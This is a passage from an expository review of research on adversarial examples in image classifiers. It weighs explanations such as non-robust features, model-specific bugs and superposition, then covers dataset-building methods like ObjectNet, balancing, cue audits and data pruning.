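*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) proposes that features such as backgrounds, colours and camera angles may make networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The experiments with tints and backgrounds are direct evidence against this as a general rule.

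*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also groups perturbations with fur colour and background, as factors that don't determine the label. Its defence learns separate internal variables for the factors that determine the label and those that don't, and classifies using only the former. On artificial data, separating the variables raised accuracy under a heavy attack from 61.4% to at least 71.8%, which suggests that ignoring irrelevant factors can make a classifier more robust. However, the researchers generated the irrelevant factors independently of the label, so training wouldn't teach a classifier to use them as cues, as it can with a backdrop that correlates with the label.

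On CIFAR-10, the full defence reached an average robust accuracy of 86.39% across several attacks, about four points above the best earlier method. The defence also uses a generative model to remove perturbations before classifying an image, so this result doesn't show how much the separation contributed.

Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, are more cautious. They say there is no consensus on why adversarial examples exist, and treat non-robust features as one of several possible hidden causes, along with excessive linearity and statistical fluctuations. To avoid choosing among these, they use instrumental variables, a method from economics. An economist might estimate the effect of education on earnings by using people's distance from a college, which affects their education but presumably has no direct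 effect on their pay. Kim and colleagues similarly use the change that a perturbation causes inside an adversarially trained network to find internal features that still lead to the correct label. The spurious correlations they want to avoid are misleading links in the researcher's analysis of adversarial examples, rather than cues such as backdrops.

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the visible features they study may differ from the imperceptible ones that other researchers blame for networks' vulnerability to small perturbations. Their results therefore don't refute that explanation. They count Ilyas and colleagues among its proponents, although a pattern can meet the definition of a non-robust feature whether or not it is spurious.

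### When the trade-off disappears

The trade-off between resisting perturbations and ignoring spurious features has exceptions, even for strong cues. Wang, Pan and Wang looked for them in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), using a simplified form of adversarial training. They fitted a linear classifier, used it to perturb the training data once, and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then tested both classifiers on balanced data, in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

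With a maximum-norm budget of 0.01, the second classifier sometimes did better on the balanced data. This happened when the spurious feature was only moderately correlated with the label, or when the correlation was strong but the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. It did worse when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly. For L2 perturbations, the researchers found no consistent improvement.

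A rough calculation may explain why. Suppose the core feature leans towards the correct label by μ₁ on average. The spurious feature leans by μ₂ towards the correct label in a fraction ζ of examples and towards the wrong label in the rest, so on average it leans towards the correct label by (2ζ − 1)μ₂. If the first classifier gives both features positive weight, a maximum-norm attack lowers both averages by ε. The table uses ε = 0.1 to make the changes easier to see.

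| Case | Core feature's lean | Spurious feature's lean |
|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.7, μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 1 | 1 to 0.9 (−10%) | 0.4 to 0.3 (−25%) |
| ζ = 0.95, μ₁ = 3, μ₂ = 1 | 3 to 2.9 (−3%) | 0.9 to 0.8 (−11%) |
| ζ = 0.95, μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 3 | 1 to 0.9 (−10%) | 2.7 to 2.6 (−4%) |

In the first two cases, the spurious feature loses a larger share of its value than the core feature does, so the second classifier would tend to rely on it less. In the last case, the core feature loses the larger share. This calculation ignores how widely the features vary, but the full analysis accounts for that.

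These exceptions largely fit the earlier theory, which predicted that maximum-norm training increases reliance on spurious features only if those features have a larger scale. Wang and colleagues add cases in which reliance falls. Such cases might explain the unexpected results for the wider ResNet-50, but nobody has measured how clearly that network's core and spurious features separate the classes. The 2026 experiments used only artificial data with two features, and the researchers say that separability is hard to measure in real data. They found that adversarial training with new perturbations at every step gave similar results, but they have not proved that it always will.

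Changing the form of the perturbation may also help. In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that the small perturbations in ordinary adversarial training are poorly suited to removing correlations with backgrounds. They instead compute one perturbation for all the images from the same source, so that it captures what their backgrounds have in common, such as green grass. They trained a network on objects with backgrounds from the same class and tested it on objects with random backgrounds. Its accuracy was 72.6%, only slightly above the 71.9% for standard training.

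### What "spurious" can mean

In the linear example, adversarial training can remove a model's reliance on one spurious cue and increase its reliance on another. Suppose X2 is now a copy of X1 at a tenth of the scale. A model that uses only X2 needs a weight of 10 to predict Y, so moving X2 by 0.5 changes the prediction by 5. The resulting loss is 25, compared with 0.25 for a model that uses only X1. Maximum-norm training would therefore ignore X2, but it would rely entirely on an equally spurious cue with twice the scale of X1.

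The effect of adversarial training on a cue therefore depends on how well the cue predicts the label and whether an attacker can reverse it within the perturbation budget, not on whether the cue is spurious. The table gives the expected effect on four kinds of image cue.

| | Small perturbation can reverse it | Small perturbation can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Faint scanner trace: less reliance | Studio backdrop: possibly more reliance |
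| Core | Fine fur texture: less reliance | Animal's overall shape: possibly more reliance |

A classifier that stops using the fine fur texture could rely more on the backdrop as a result. In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training favours the one strong feature over the 100 weak ones, and the strong feature need not be a core feature. If it were a backdrop and the weak features were traces of the animal's fur, the classifier more robust to small perturbations would also be the one that failed when the backdrop changed.

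The claim that adversarial examples exploit spurious features is almost true by definition if "spurious" covers everything in an image that people would ignore, and the experiments with backgrounds don't contradict it. If "spurious" instead means a cue that predicts the label but has no part in making it true, the claim fails as a general explanation, because some spurious cues make a model harder to fool with small perturbations, and some of the patterns that attackers reverse may belong to the object itself.

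## Weaknesses that belong to one model, and rival explanations

The dataset-based explanation applies only if the pattern that an attacker reverses is in the training data, whether that pattern is spurious or belongs to the object. Adversarial bugs depend instead on a quirk of one trained model, which a second model with the same design and training images doesn't share.

### Examples built to fool a single network

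Nakkiran found a way to make adversarial bugs on purpose. He trained a ResNet-18, f, on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, from different starting weights. An ordinary targeted attack alters an image x to lower f's loss on a chosen wrong label t. Nakkiran added the average loss of the other ten networks on the true label y:

minimise L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255

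If all the networks associate a pattern with class t, adding the pattern lowers f's loss but raises the average loss of the others. The search therefore favours changes that affect only f.

He tested the finished examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used in the search. He also built a training set from each kind of example and trained new networks on it. These sets used the fixed relabelling of Ilyas and colleagues, which gives each class the label of the next one.

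| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the chosen label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New network gives the chosen label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the examples: true class of ordinary images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the examples: next class in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The search only kept the examples from fooling ten particular networks, but they almost never fooled an eleventh either. A new network trained on the examples learned nothing useful about real photographs. It learned to match the visible animals with the wrong labels, so it scored well below the 10% expected from guessing.

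Crawford and colleagues repeated this in 2026 and got 7.8% with fixed relabelling. With random labels, accuracy was 11.3%, barely above guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations.

The training test matters because an example can fail to transfer and still use a predictive pattern. For instance, Tramèr and colleagues trained linear and quadratic models on altered digits, and the two models had separate weaknesses that both came from the data. Nakkiran's examples fail to transfer, and a model trained on them also learns nothing useful, which is much better evidence of a bug than failure to transfer alone.

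These perturbations may not be pure bugs, however. The added term rewards any change that makes the other networks more confident of the true class, so the perturbations could strengthen non-robust features of that class. Crawford and colleagues warn that the perturbations may also contain some non-robust features of the target class, and think bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

### A weakness caused by wrong labels

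Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern to learn. Its images are the size of CIFAR-10 photographs and are either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel. A tenth of the labels are wrong. A classifier that checks whether the image is mostly dark or light could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel.

A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them was far more fragile. Changing each pixel by 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image, although the network had been robust after only one pass through the data. Nakkiran attributes the fragility to fitting the wrong labels, which forces the network to change its answer very sharply between nearly identical images.

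The dataset is partly responsible for the vulnerability here, but only because it contains errors. Engstrom and colleagues point out that standard networks trained on this data become vulnerable only with label noise or overfitting. They add that fixing bugs would not remove the useful non-robust features.

Nakkiran's case depends on what counts as a feature of the data. He rejects the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, there is a fragile function that matches it on all ordinary inputs. He therefore wants a definition based on the geometry of the data, without reference to the classifiers under consideration, but says he knows of no satisfactory one.

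### How many successful attacks exploit one model

Nakkiran deliberately looked for bugs, so his results don't show how often an ordinary attack exploits one. To estimate this, Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and averaged their predicted probabilities. They then measured how much the average changed when they replaced an ordinary image with its adversarial version.

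Their measure of movement is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and largest when they have no overlap. They divided it by the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved:

score = distance(copies' output on x, copies' output on x′) ÷ average distance between the two classes

A score near 0 means the copies' output hardly changed, so the example is probably a bug. If a perturbation makes the attacked network classify a dog as a frog and scores 1, the copies' output changed as much as it normally does between a real dog and a real frog.

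A cut-off of 0.10 is strict, and a score above it doesn't mean that the example transfers. With two classes and the usual definition of the distance, the score is about 0.11 when the copies' confidence in the right class falls from 99% to 95%. If their confidence falls to 60%, the score is about 0.47, although the copies still give the right answer.

Crawford and colleagues applied this to successful targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The table also shows results for a second ResNet-50, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which is explained below.

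| ε | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: scores below 0.10 | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: scores below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most of the smallest attacks that succeed against the standard network seem to exploit quirks of that network, while almost all attacks at 8/255 also affect its copies. The same pattern appeared on SVHN at larger budgets, where the share of low scores fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

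The percentages are shares of successful attacks, and few attacks succeed at 1/255. The standard network correctly classified 94.1% of the unaltered images, so bugs account for roughly 18% of all test images at 1/255, rising to 36% at 3/255 and then falling to 14% at 5/255.

Bugs still exist at 8/255, since any change that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255. Nakkiran's search at 8/255 found a non-transferring example for nearly every image. The 0.2% therefore describes what an ordinary gradient attack finds when different kinds of change are possible. Crawford and colleagues suggest that training shapes the loss mainly around predictive features, so an attack that follows the gradient usually changes those features. Removing every non-robust feature from a dataset could still leave many bugs for a determined attacker to find.

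Low scores were also common against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, occurring in 42.8% of successful attacks at 5/255. But so few attacks succeeded that the low-scoring ones amount to only about 4% of all test images. Adversarial training therefore seems to protect against both kinds of weakness.

### Cropping the image and smoothing the loss

Bugs usually lost their target label when the images were randomly changed. Crawford and colleagues had trained their network on images with random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes, and they applied the same changes to adversarial examples made with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Bugs made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the label of the original image.

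A predictive pattern should survive these changes, because training encouraged the network to use patterns that do. The test therefore supports the distinction without counting errors on other networks. It is weaker evidence for a defence, because the attack was not designed to survive cropping or rotation. An attacker who expected these changes could search for bugs that survive them.

In the examples that Crawford and colleagues plotted, a bug also sits in a narrow dip in the loss on the target label, so a small random change to the image raises that loss sharply. The dip is much wider for an example that uses predictive features, as it is for an ordinary photograph.

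This led them to test sharpness-aware minimisation. Standard training looks for weights w with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them:

minimise over w the average of [ max over ‖e‖ < ρ of L(w + e, x, y) ]

SAM applies the change e to the network's weights, whereas adversarial training changes the input. As the table shows, SAM cut the share of low scores at 1/255 by more than half and raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. On SVHN at 3/255, it cut the share from 34.7% to 0.2%.

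Other researchers had suggested that SAM makes networks learn more robust features. Crawford and colleagues tested this by searching for the smallest perturbation that fools a network, following the gradients of its copies so that the perturbation acts on features they share. On average, the perturbation had to change pixels by up to 0.013 (about 3/255) for both the standard network and the SAM network, and by up to 0.051 (about 13/255) for the adversarially trained network. SAM had removed many of the bugs but left the shared features as fragile as before, which is good evidence that the two weaknesses are separate.

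The ensemble measure does not separate the effects of the data from those of the architecture. All five CIFAR-10 networks were ResNet-50s trained with the same procedure, so a flaw built into that design would also affect the copies, and the measure would wrongly count it as a feature of the data. Conversely, if the attacked network happened to learn a predictive pattern that its four copies missed, an attack on that pattern would look like a bug.

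Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not work where training runs vary a lot. They chose convolutional networks partly because repeated runs tend to give similar decision boundaries. The score also counts any change in the copies' output, even if it isn't towards the attacker's label. Adding copies with other architectures would show how much of the shared weakness is specific to the ResNet design.

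### The same images with a different training task

If non-robust features are in the photographs themselves, we might expect networks that learn from those photographs in other ways to use them too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with three kinds of self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond similarly to two altered copies of one image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise.

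They used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to rebuild the training images from the responses of supervised networks, making one set with robust features and one with non-robust features. They then trained new networks on each set, fitted a linear classifier to what the networks had learned, and tested it on ordinary images. The table shows accuracy as a fraction of what the same kind of training achieves with the original photographs.

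| Training | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked images | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Non-robust features were at least as useful as robust ones for supervised learning on CIFAR-10, but they were much less useful under the other three training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

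Adversarial examples showed the same division. They transferred well among a supervised ResNet, DenseNet and Inception network, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNet-50s. This seriously weakens any claim that all learners pick up the same patterns from a set of images. It also fits the results of Springer and colleagues, whose targeted attacks from a standard ResNet-50 almost always failed on CLIP, although CLIP's training images were also different.

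The loss of usefulness has a less damaging explanation, though. An image rebuilt from a standard network's responses still looks mostly like its starting image. Labels train a supervised network to use the faint added pattern. Self-supervised training doesn't use labels, so the network will probably learn the much stronger visible content, which is unrelated to the label. Its failure would then be better evidence of what self-supervised training favors than of whether the pattern predicts the label.

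The disagreement is also partly about words. The supervised results confirm that these features are useful as Ilyas and colleagues define the word, while Li and colleagues reserve "truly useful" for features that help under every kind of training. Li and colleagues' transfer results limit the dataset account more than their definition does, because the networks in those tests learned from ordinary photographs. Two networks seem to need similar training tasks, as well as the same images, to share a weakness.

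### Features packed into too few dimensions

A rival explanation attributes the weakness to how networks store what they learn. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers of fixed length, and interpretability researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A list of 20 numbers allows only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition.

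The overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, each of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit the second term. In their toy model, a network must compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct all 100. If it stores every feature at full length, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap between two features' directions is at least 0.20.

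An ordinary input activates few features, so little interference builds up. An attacker can shift all the features at once, choosing each shift's direction so that the effects add. With overlaps of about 0.2, moving each of the 100 features by 0.01 changes one reading by about 0.21, compared with 0.01 in a network without overlap. The perturbation would look like noise because most of the features it changes have nothing to do with the one under attack.

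Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks on data in which features were present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and attacks did more damage. This relation did not hold around one arrangement, in which features form pairs that point in opposite directions. There, the networks temporarily became more robust. Making networks robust through adversarial training also reduced superposition. In one pair of networks they compared closely, the standard network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

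Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a real network, so the evidence from real networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features, to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets from 0 to 5. The reconstruction errors were smaller for the more robust networks, and they inferred that these networks have less superposition. However, a network's activity might also be easier to reconstruct if the network has learned to ignore fine detail.

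Gorton and Lewis also counted active features. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, as one would expect from interference. A weaker, one-step attack hardly changed the number there. They think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they can't measure what share it causes in real networks.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) makes a more limited claim, that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. The paper also explains how superposition could make attacks transfer between networks. Which features occur together in the data affects how a network arranges its feature directions, and that arrangement determines which perturbations work. Two networks trained on similar data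 may therefore end up with similar interference. In the paper's artificial task, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements became more alike.

They derived the best perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k in a linear network. It is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where W maps the input to the compressed layer and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Perturbations from a standard gradient attack matched it closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weak evidence for their account, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, and a gradient attack on a linear network should come close to it with or without superposition. The transfer result is better evidence.

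The data matters in this account too, but the attacker can use features that have no connection with the label and only overlap with features that do.

The results from the relabelled training sets are harder to explain by interference alone, because real frogs need not contain the unrelated features that made the old network classify a dog as a frog. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere. This could explain the results if the new network packs its features in much the same way as the old one.

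### Fragile parts of robust features

The distinction between robust and non-robust features may be too sharp. If the two kinds are entangled, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues, many non-robust features are small parts of robust ones rather than statistical artefacts unrelated to the animal.

The researchers looked for entangled features by training networks on relabelled images, which should make them rely on non-robust features, and then testing them on robustified images. If robust and non-robust features had nothing in common, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

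On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing scores about 11%, networks trained with fixed relabelling scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on images rebuilt from networks with training budgets of 1/16 to 1. On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, they scored only 11.1% to 14.3%. Fixed relabelling makes this a demanding test because any robust feature the network learned would point to the wrong class. But the rebuilt images may also contain non-robust features, as Crawford and colleagues later found for networks trained on such images, so the scores don't prove that the features belong to the same pattern.

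Entanglement could explain why two standard networks often share less than one might expect. One could recognize dogs by their noses and the other by their ears, with equal accuracy. The paper reports that a standard ResNet-50 classified 58.3% of test images rebuilt from another standard ResNet-50, but 79.9% of those rebuilt from a slightly robust one. Evidently, the features the standard network had learned were closer to those of the slightly robust network than to those of the other standard network.

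### Changing the data or the architecture

These accounts lead to different predictions for models that share only their data or only their design. Some of the predictions in the table are inferences, because the researchers did not always state them explicitly.

| Explanation | Same data, different architecture | Same architecture, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features in the data | Transfer, if both models learn the same features | Transfer only if both datasets contain the same patterns |
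| Adversarial bugs | Almost no transfer | Almost no transfer |
| Shortcuts tied to the training task | Transfer, if the task is the same | Unclear, but less likely if the task differs |
| Superposition | Transfer, if both models arrange features alike | Weak transfer, unless features occur together in similar ways |
| Entangled features | Partial transfer, because models may use different parts of an object | Some transfer, if the datasets show similar objects |

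Bugs can't explain why attacks transfer, because attacks that exploit them hardly affect even a copy with the same data and design. Bugs can explain some failures to transfer, especially at small budgets. Attacks do transfer between architectures trained on the same data, but usually less well than within one family. Any account based on shared features can explain this if different designs learn overlapping sets of features, so these results don't show which of the remaining four explanations is right.

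There is less evidence for the other column. Attacks computed on ImageNet networks also harmed classifiers for birds and cars. This is consistent with entangled features, because fur, feathers and edges appear in many collections, but also with non-robust features common to photographs in general. Attacks transferred poorly between Li and colleagues' ResNet-50s, even though the networks shared both images and architecture. Only the account based on training tasks predicts this without further assumptions.

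A more decisive test would keep the images, labels and training task fixed and vary how tightly a network has to pack its features. Stevinson and colleagues have already built suitable vision transformers, which classify CIFAR-100's 100 classes through a bottleneck layer of 20 to 100 dimensions. If shared interference causes transfer, attacks should transfer much better between networks that pack their features alike. If predictive patterns cause it, the bottleneck's width should matter little as long as both networks still learn the patterns, and a wide network trained on perturbations made on a narrow one should learn to recognise real photographs.

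## Building datasets with fewer exploitable cues

Most explanations of shared weaknesses attribute them partly to training data, so dataset builders may be able to prevent some of them. Builders can vary how they collect examples, audit the examples for exploitable cues, repair the dataset, and test models trained on it. Most of these methods target cues that a person can see or name, and they help much less with patterns too faint for people to notice.

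### Photographing every class everywhere

People mostly post photographs they want to share, so photographs on the web tend to show objects in typical places and poses. To avoid this, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects at home for *ObjectNet*. For each picture, the researchers randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to place the object. Workers saw almost no example pictures, because examples might have steered them towards a typical chair or teapot.

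The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs of 313 kinds of object, and the researchers rejected about 48% of them. Many workers had photographed a screen instead of a real object. Others worked in shared premises, so many objects would have had the same backgrounds. At about a minute and a half per object and ten dollars an hour, the workers' pay comes to roughly $24,000, or 48 cents for each of the 50,000 photographs kept. A million photographs would cost about half a million dollars at that rate.

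Random assignment breaks the link between an object and its room, viewpoint or rotation, but other visible cues remain. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that some classes still tend to have particular colours, and that people are more likely to hold some objects than others. Using many photographers can also weaken faint cues that come from equipment. Each worker took only about 16 photographs on average, so the noise of any one phone can't correlate with a label across much of the dataset. Neither method removes a faint texture that belongs to the object, because it appears in every room and on every phone.

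Image classifiers trained on ImageNet did 40% to 45% worse on ObjectNet. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that part of this drop came from clutter, because ObjectNet's photographs often show several objects. When he cropped each picture to the labelled object, accuracy rose by about 20% to 30%. He estimated that a gap of at least 15% would remain after cropping. His test can't separate the effect of clutter from that of misleading backgrounds, since cropping removes both.

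The drop in accuracy on ObjectNet shows that ImageNet models depend on typical conditions, but not that training on varied photographs would fix this, because ObjectNet is only a test set and its licence forbids training on it. Xiao and colleagues provide better evidence that variety helps. Their network handled misleading backgrounds much better after they randomised the backgrounds in its training images.

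### What balancing costs

A builder who already has a dataset can balance it instead. Suppose 95% of 1,000 portraits of women have a light backdrop and 95% of 1,000 portraits of men have a dark one. The builder can discard portraits of women with light backdrops and men with dark ones, or collect more portraits of women with dark backdrops and men with light ones.

| | Women, light | Women, dark | Men, light | Men, dark | Total | Backdrop agrees with label |
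|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 | 2,000 | 95% |
| After discarding | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 50% |
| After collecting | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 3,800 | 50% |

In both balanced sets, a rule based on the backdrop is no better than guessing. Discarding removes 1,800 portraits, or 90% of the data, while collecting requires 1,800 new ones, all of the unusual kind. She could instead use each of the 100 unusual portraits 19 times during training. This keeps all the data and requires no new portraits, but a network may memorise the repeated ones, as seems to have happened with Waterbirds.

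If two classes are equal in size and a cue agrees with the label in a share p of examples, discarding examples to balance the groups keeps a share 2(1 − p) of the data. At 99% agreement, only 2% is left. A second cue leaves far less. If a watermark also agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the backdrop within each class, only two or three of the 1,000 women will lack both cues, and balancing all eight groups would leave about 20 portraits. In extreme cases, as *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) points out, some groups are missing altogether, so balancing is impossible.

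Discarding examples also makes accidental correlations larger. If half of all portraits have some irrelevant attribute, its frequency will typically differ between the classes by about 2 percentage points with 1,000 portraits per class, and by about 7 points with 100. Among thousands of such attributes, a few will differ by more than 20 points in the smaller dataset and could become new cues.

Balancing can work against an imperceptible cue if the builder has a record of its source. For example, she can balance X-rays by scanner even if she can't see the trace each scanner leaves. Balancing helps little against a non-robust feature that belongs to the class itself. In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of the weak features has the same sign as the label for 99.9% of inputs. Balancing against it would leave well under 1% of the data and throw away real information about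 the label.

### Finding a cue and checking whether a model uses it

Dataset builders have to find a cue before they can balance it. An audit searches the data for attributes that correlate with a label, then checks whether trained models depend on them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated both steps for text.

The researchers sampled 5,000 training examples and gave a language model batches of them without labels. The model proposed surface patterns, such as a negative word in the second sentence, and wrote each as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The researchers kept a pattern only if it correlated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part.

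The odds ratio measures the link between a pattern and a label. It is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Its pairs give the word "never" an odds ratio of 2.86 with contradiction. If a third of the pairs without "never" were contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it would be.

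A pattern can be strongly linked to a label in the data without a classifier using it. To test whether a classifier used a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava had another language model edit the pattern out of each text while preserving the correct label, then measured how far the classifier's probability for the linked label fell. Of ten patterns in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. The pattern that neither model used was still strongly linked to its label, with an odds ratio of 10.01.

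BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same sentence pairs, but RoBERTa was unaffected by three contradiction cues that BERT used. Models trained on the same data can have different weaknesses, as Tramèr and colleagues also found with digit classifiers, so a dataset builder should repeat the second part of the audit for each model.

For film reviews, 13 patterns were strongly linked to a label, but BERT relied on none of them according to the editing test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since words such as "great" are part of what makes a review positive. But the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the remaining words may have supplied the same information.

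The audit also helped the researchers repair a classifier. Classifiers trained on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, often treat the mention of a demographic group as a sign of toxicity. The researchers used the patterns they had found to sort the comments into groups, then retrained only BERT's final layer on equal numbers from each group. Accuracy on the worst of 16 groups rose from 58.97% to 71.84%, close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with groups labelled by hand. Average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%.

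The search found six of the eight demographic identities that annotators had marked in CivilComments but missed "male" and "female", so a dataset builder who relied on it alone would not have known to balance those two. It can only find features that a true-or-false program can express, which excludes topic and style. For faint patterns in images, the nearest equivalent is a statistical search like the one Mandal and colleagues ran on ImageNet.

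Auditing a dataset can't determine which of the correlations it finds are spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that this requires knowing what causes what, which nobody can test by intervening in a static dataset. For example, tides correlate with the brightness of the night because both depend on the moon. Changing the tide wouldn't brighten the sky, so the correlation is technically spurious, but it is stable and could still be useful for prediction.

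### Examples that differ only in the cue

A counterfactual pair consists of two examples that differ in the cue but have the same correct label, such as the same woman against a light backdrop and a dark one. If the builder makes the missing version of each of the 2,000 portraits, she gets 4,000 in which the backdrop agrees with the label exactly half the time. She needs no new photographs, and the balance of every other attribute stays the same because only the backdrop changes.

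The editing may itself leave a cue. If she pastes people onto new backdrops only to fill the small groups, most women on dark backdrops will have cut-out edges and most men on dark backdrops won't. A network could then learn to label a portrait as a woman when it has both a dark backdrop and cut-out edges. She can avoid this by cutting the person out of every portrait and pasting them onto a new backdrop, even if it is the same kind as the original.

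Editing a text can make its label wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava had 100 of their accepted edits checked, and 94 still had the correct label. They used the edits to test classifiers, but if a dataset builder used edits of this quality for training, about 6% of the new labels would be wrong. In Nakkiran's experiment with black-and-white images, fitting wrong labels was enough to make a network fragile.

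Blending examples is a looser alternative to editing them. Ye and colleagues describe LISA, a method that mixes two examples with the same label from different settings, or two with different labels from the same setting. Both editing and blending require the builder to know the cue or the setting. Ilyas and colleagues tried to repair a dataset without naming any cue by creating robustified images, but networks trained on these images remained vulnerable to larger or better attacks.

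### Removing a few influential examples

Some examples teach a cue far more effectively than others. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through the middle of each of 100 CIFAR-10 training images (0.2% of the training set), all from one class. They then drew the same line on test images from another class and counted how many a small ResNet assigned to the first class.

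The result depended on which 100 images they marked. They had ranked the images by the network's error early in training on the unaltered set. When they marked the 100 easiest images, the network made almost none of these mistakes, but when they marked the 100 hardest, it misclassified nearly all the marked test images. One likely reason is that the network can already classify an easy image by its core features, while on a hard image relying on the line is the quickest way to reduce the error.

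They found the same with photographs of faces. In their training set, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, and the network learned to treat glasses as a sign that someone was a man. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing as many as 97% of these men, starting with the easiest, did not help.

A dataset builder who hasn't identified a spurious cue, such as glasses, can remove the hardest examples of every class, which will include the few that contribute most to the network's reliance on the cue. This worked in Mulchandani and Kim's tests, but only for weak cues. When 95% of a class has the cue, examples with it become easy to learn, so the hardest are mostly examples without it, which the network needs in order to learn not to rely on the cue. For strong cues, the method therefore requires group labels that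 show which examples have the cue.

With group labels, pruning raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.81% to 90.93%, but average accuracy fell from 98.10% to 92.48%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.88%, and average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.07%. Sagawa and colleagues' method, which keeps all the data, reached a higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, at 77.7%.

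The timing of the removal matters too. Yang and colleagues trained networks on data with a rare cue, deleted the examples that carried it, and then trained for the same number of passes again. The networks still responded to the cue about as strongly as before. A second deletion method, which estimates the influence of the deleted examples, did no better. A dataset builder who finds a cue late may therefore have to retrain from scratch.

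### Choosing a smaller training set

Developers often shrink datasets to reduce computing costs, which can accidentally strengthen a cue. They may keep only a coreset, a subset chosen to train a model almost as well as the full set. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

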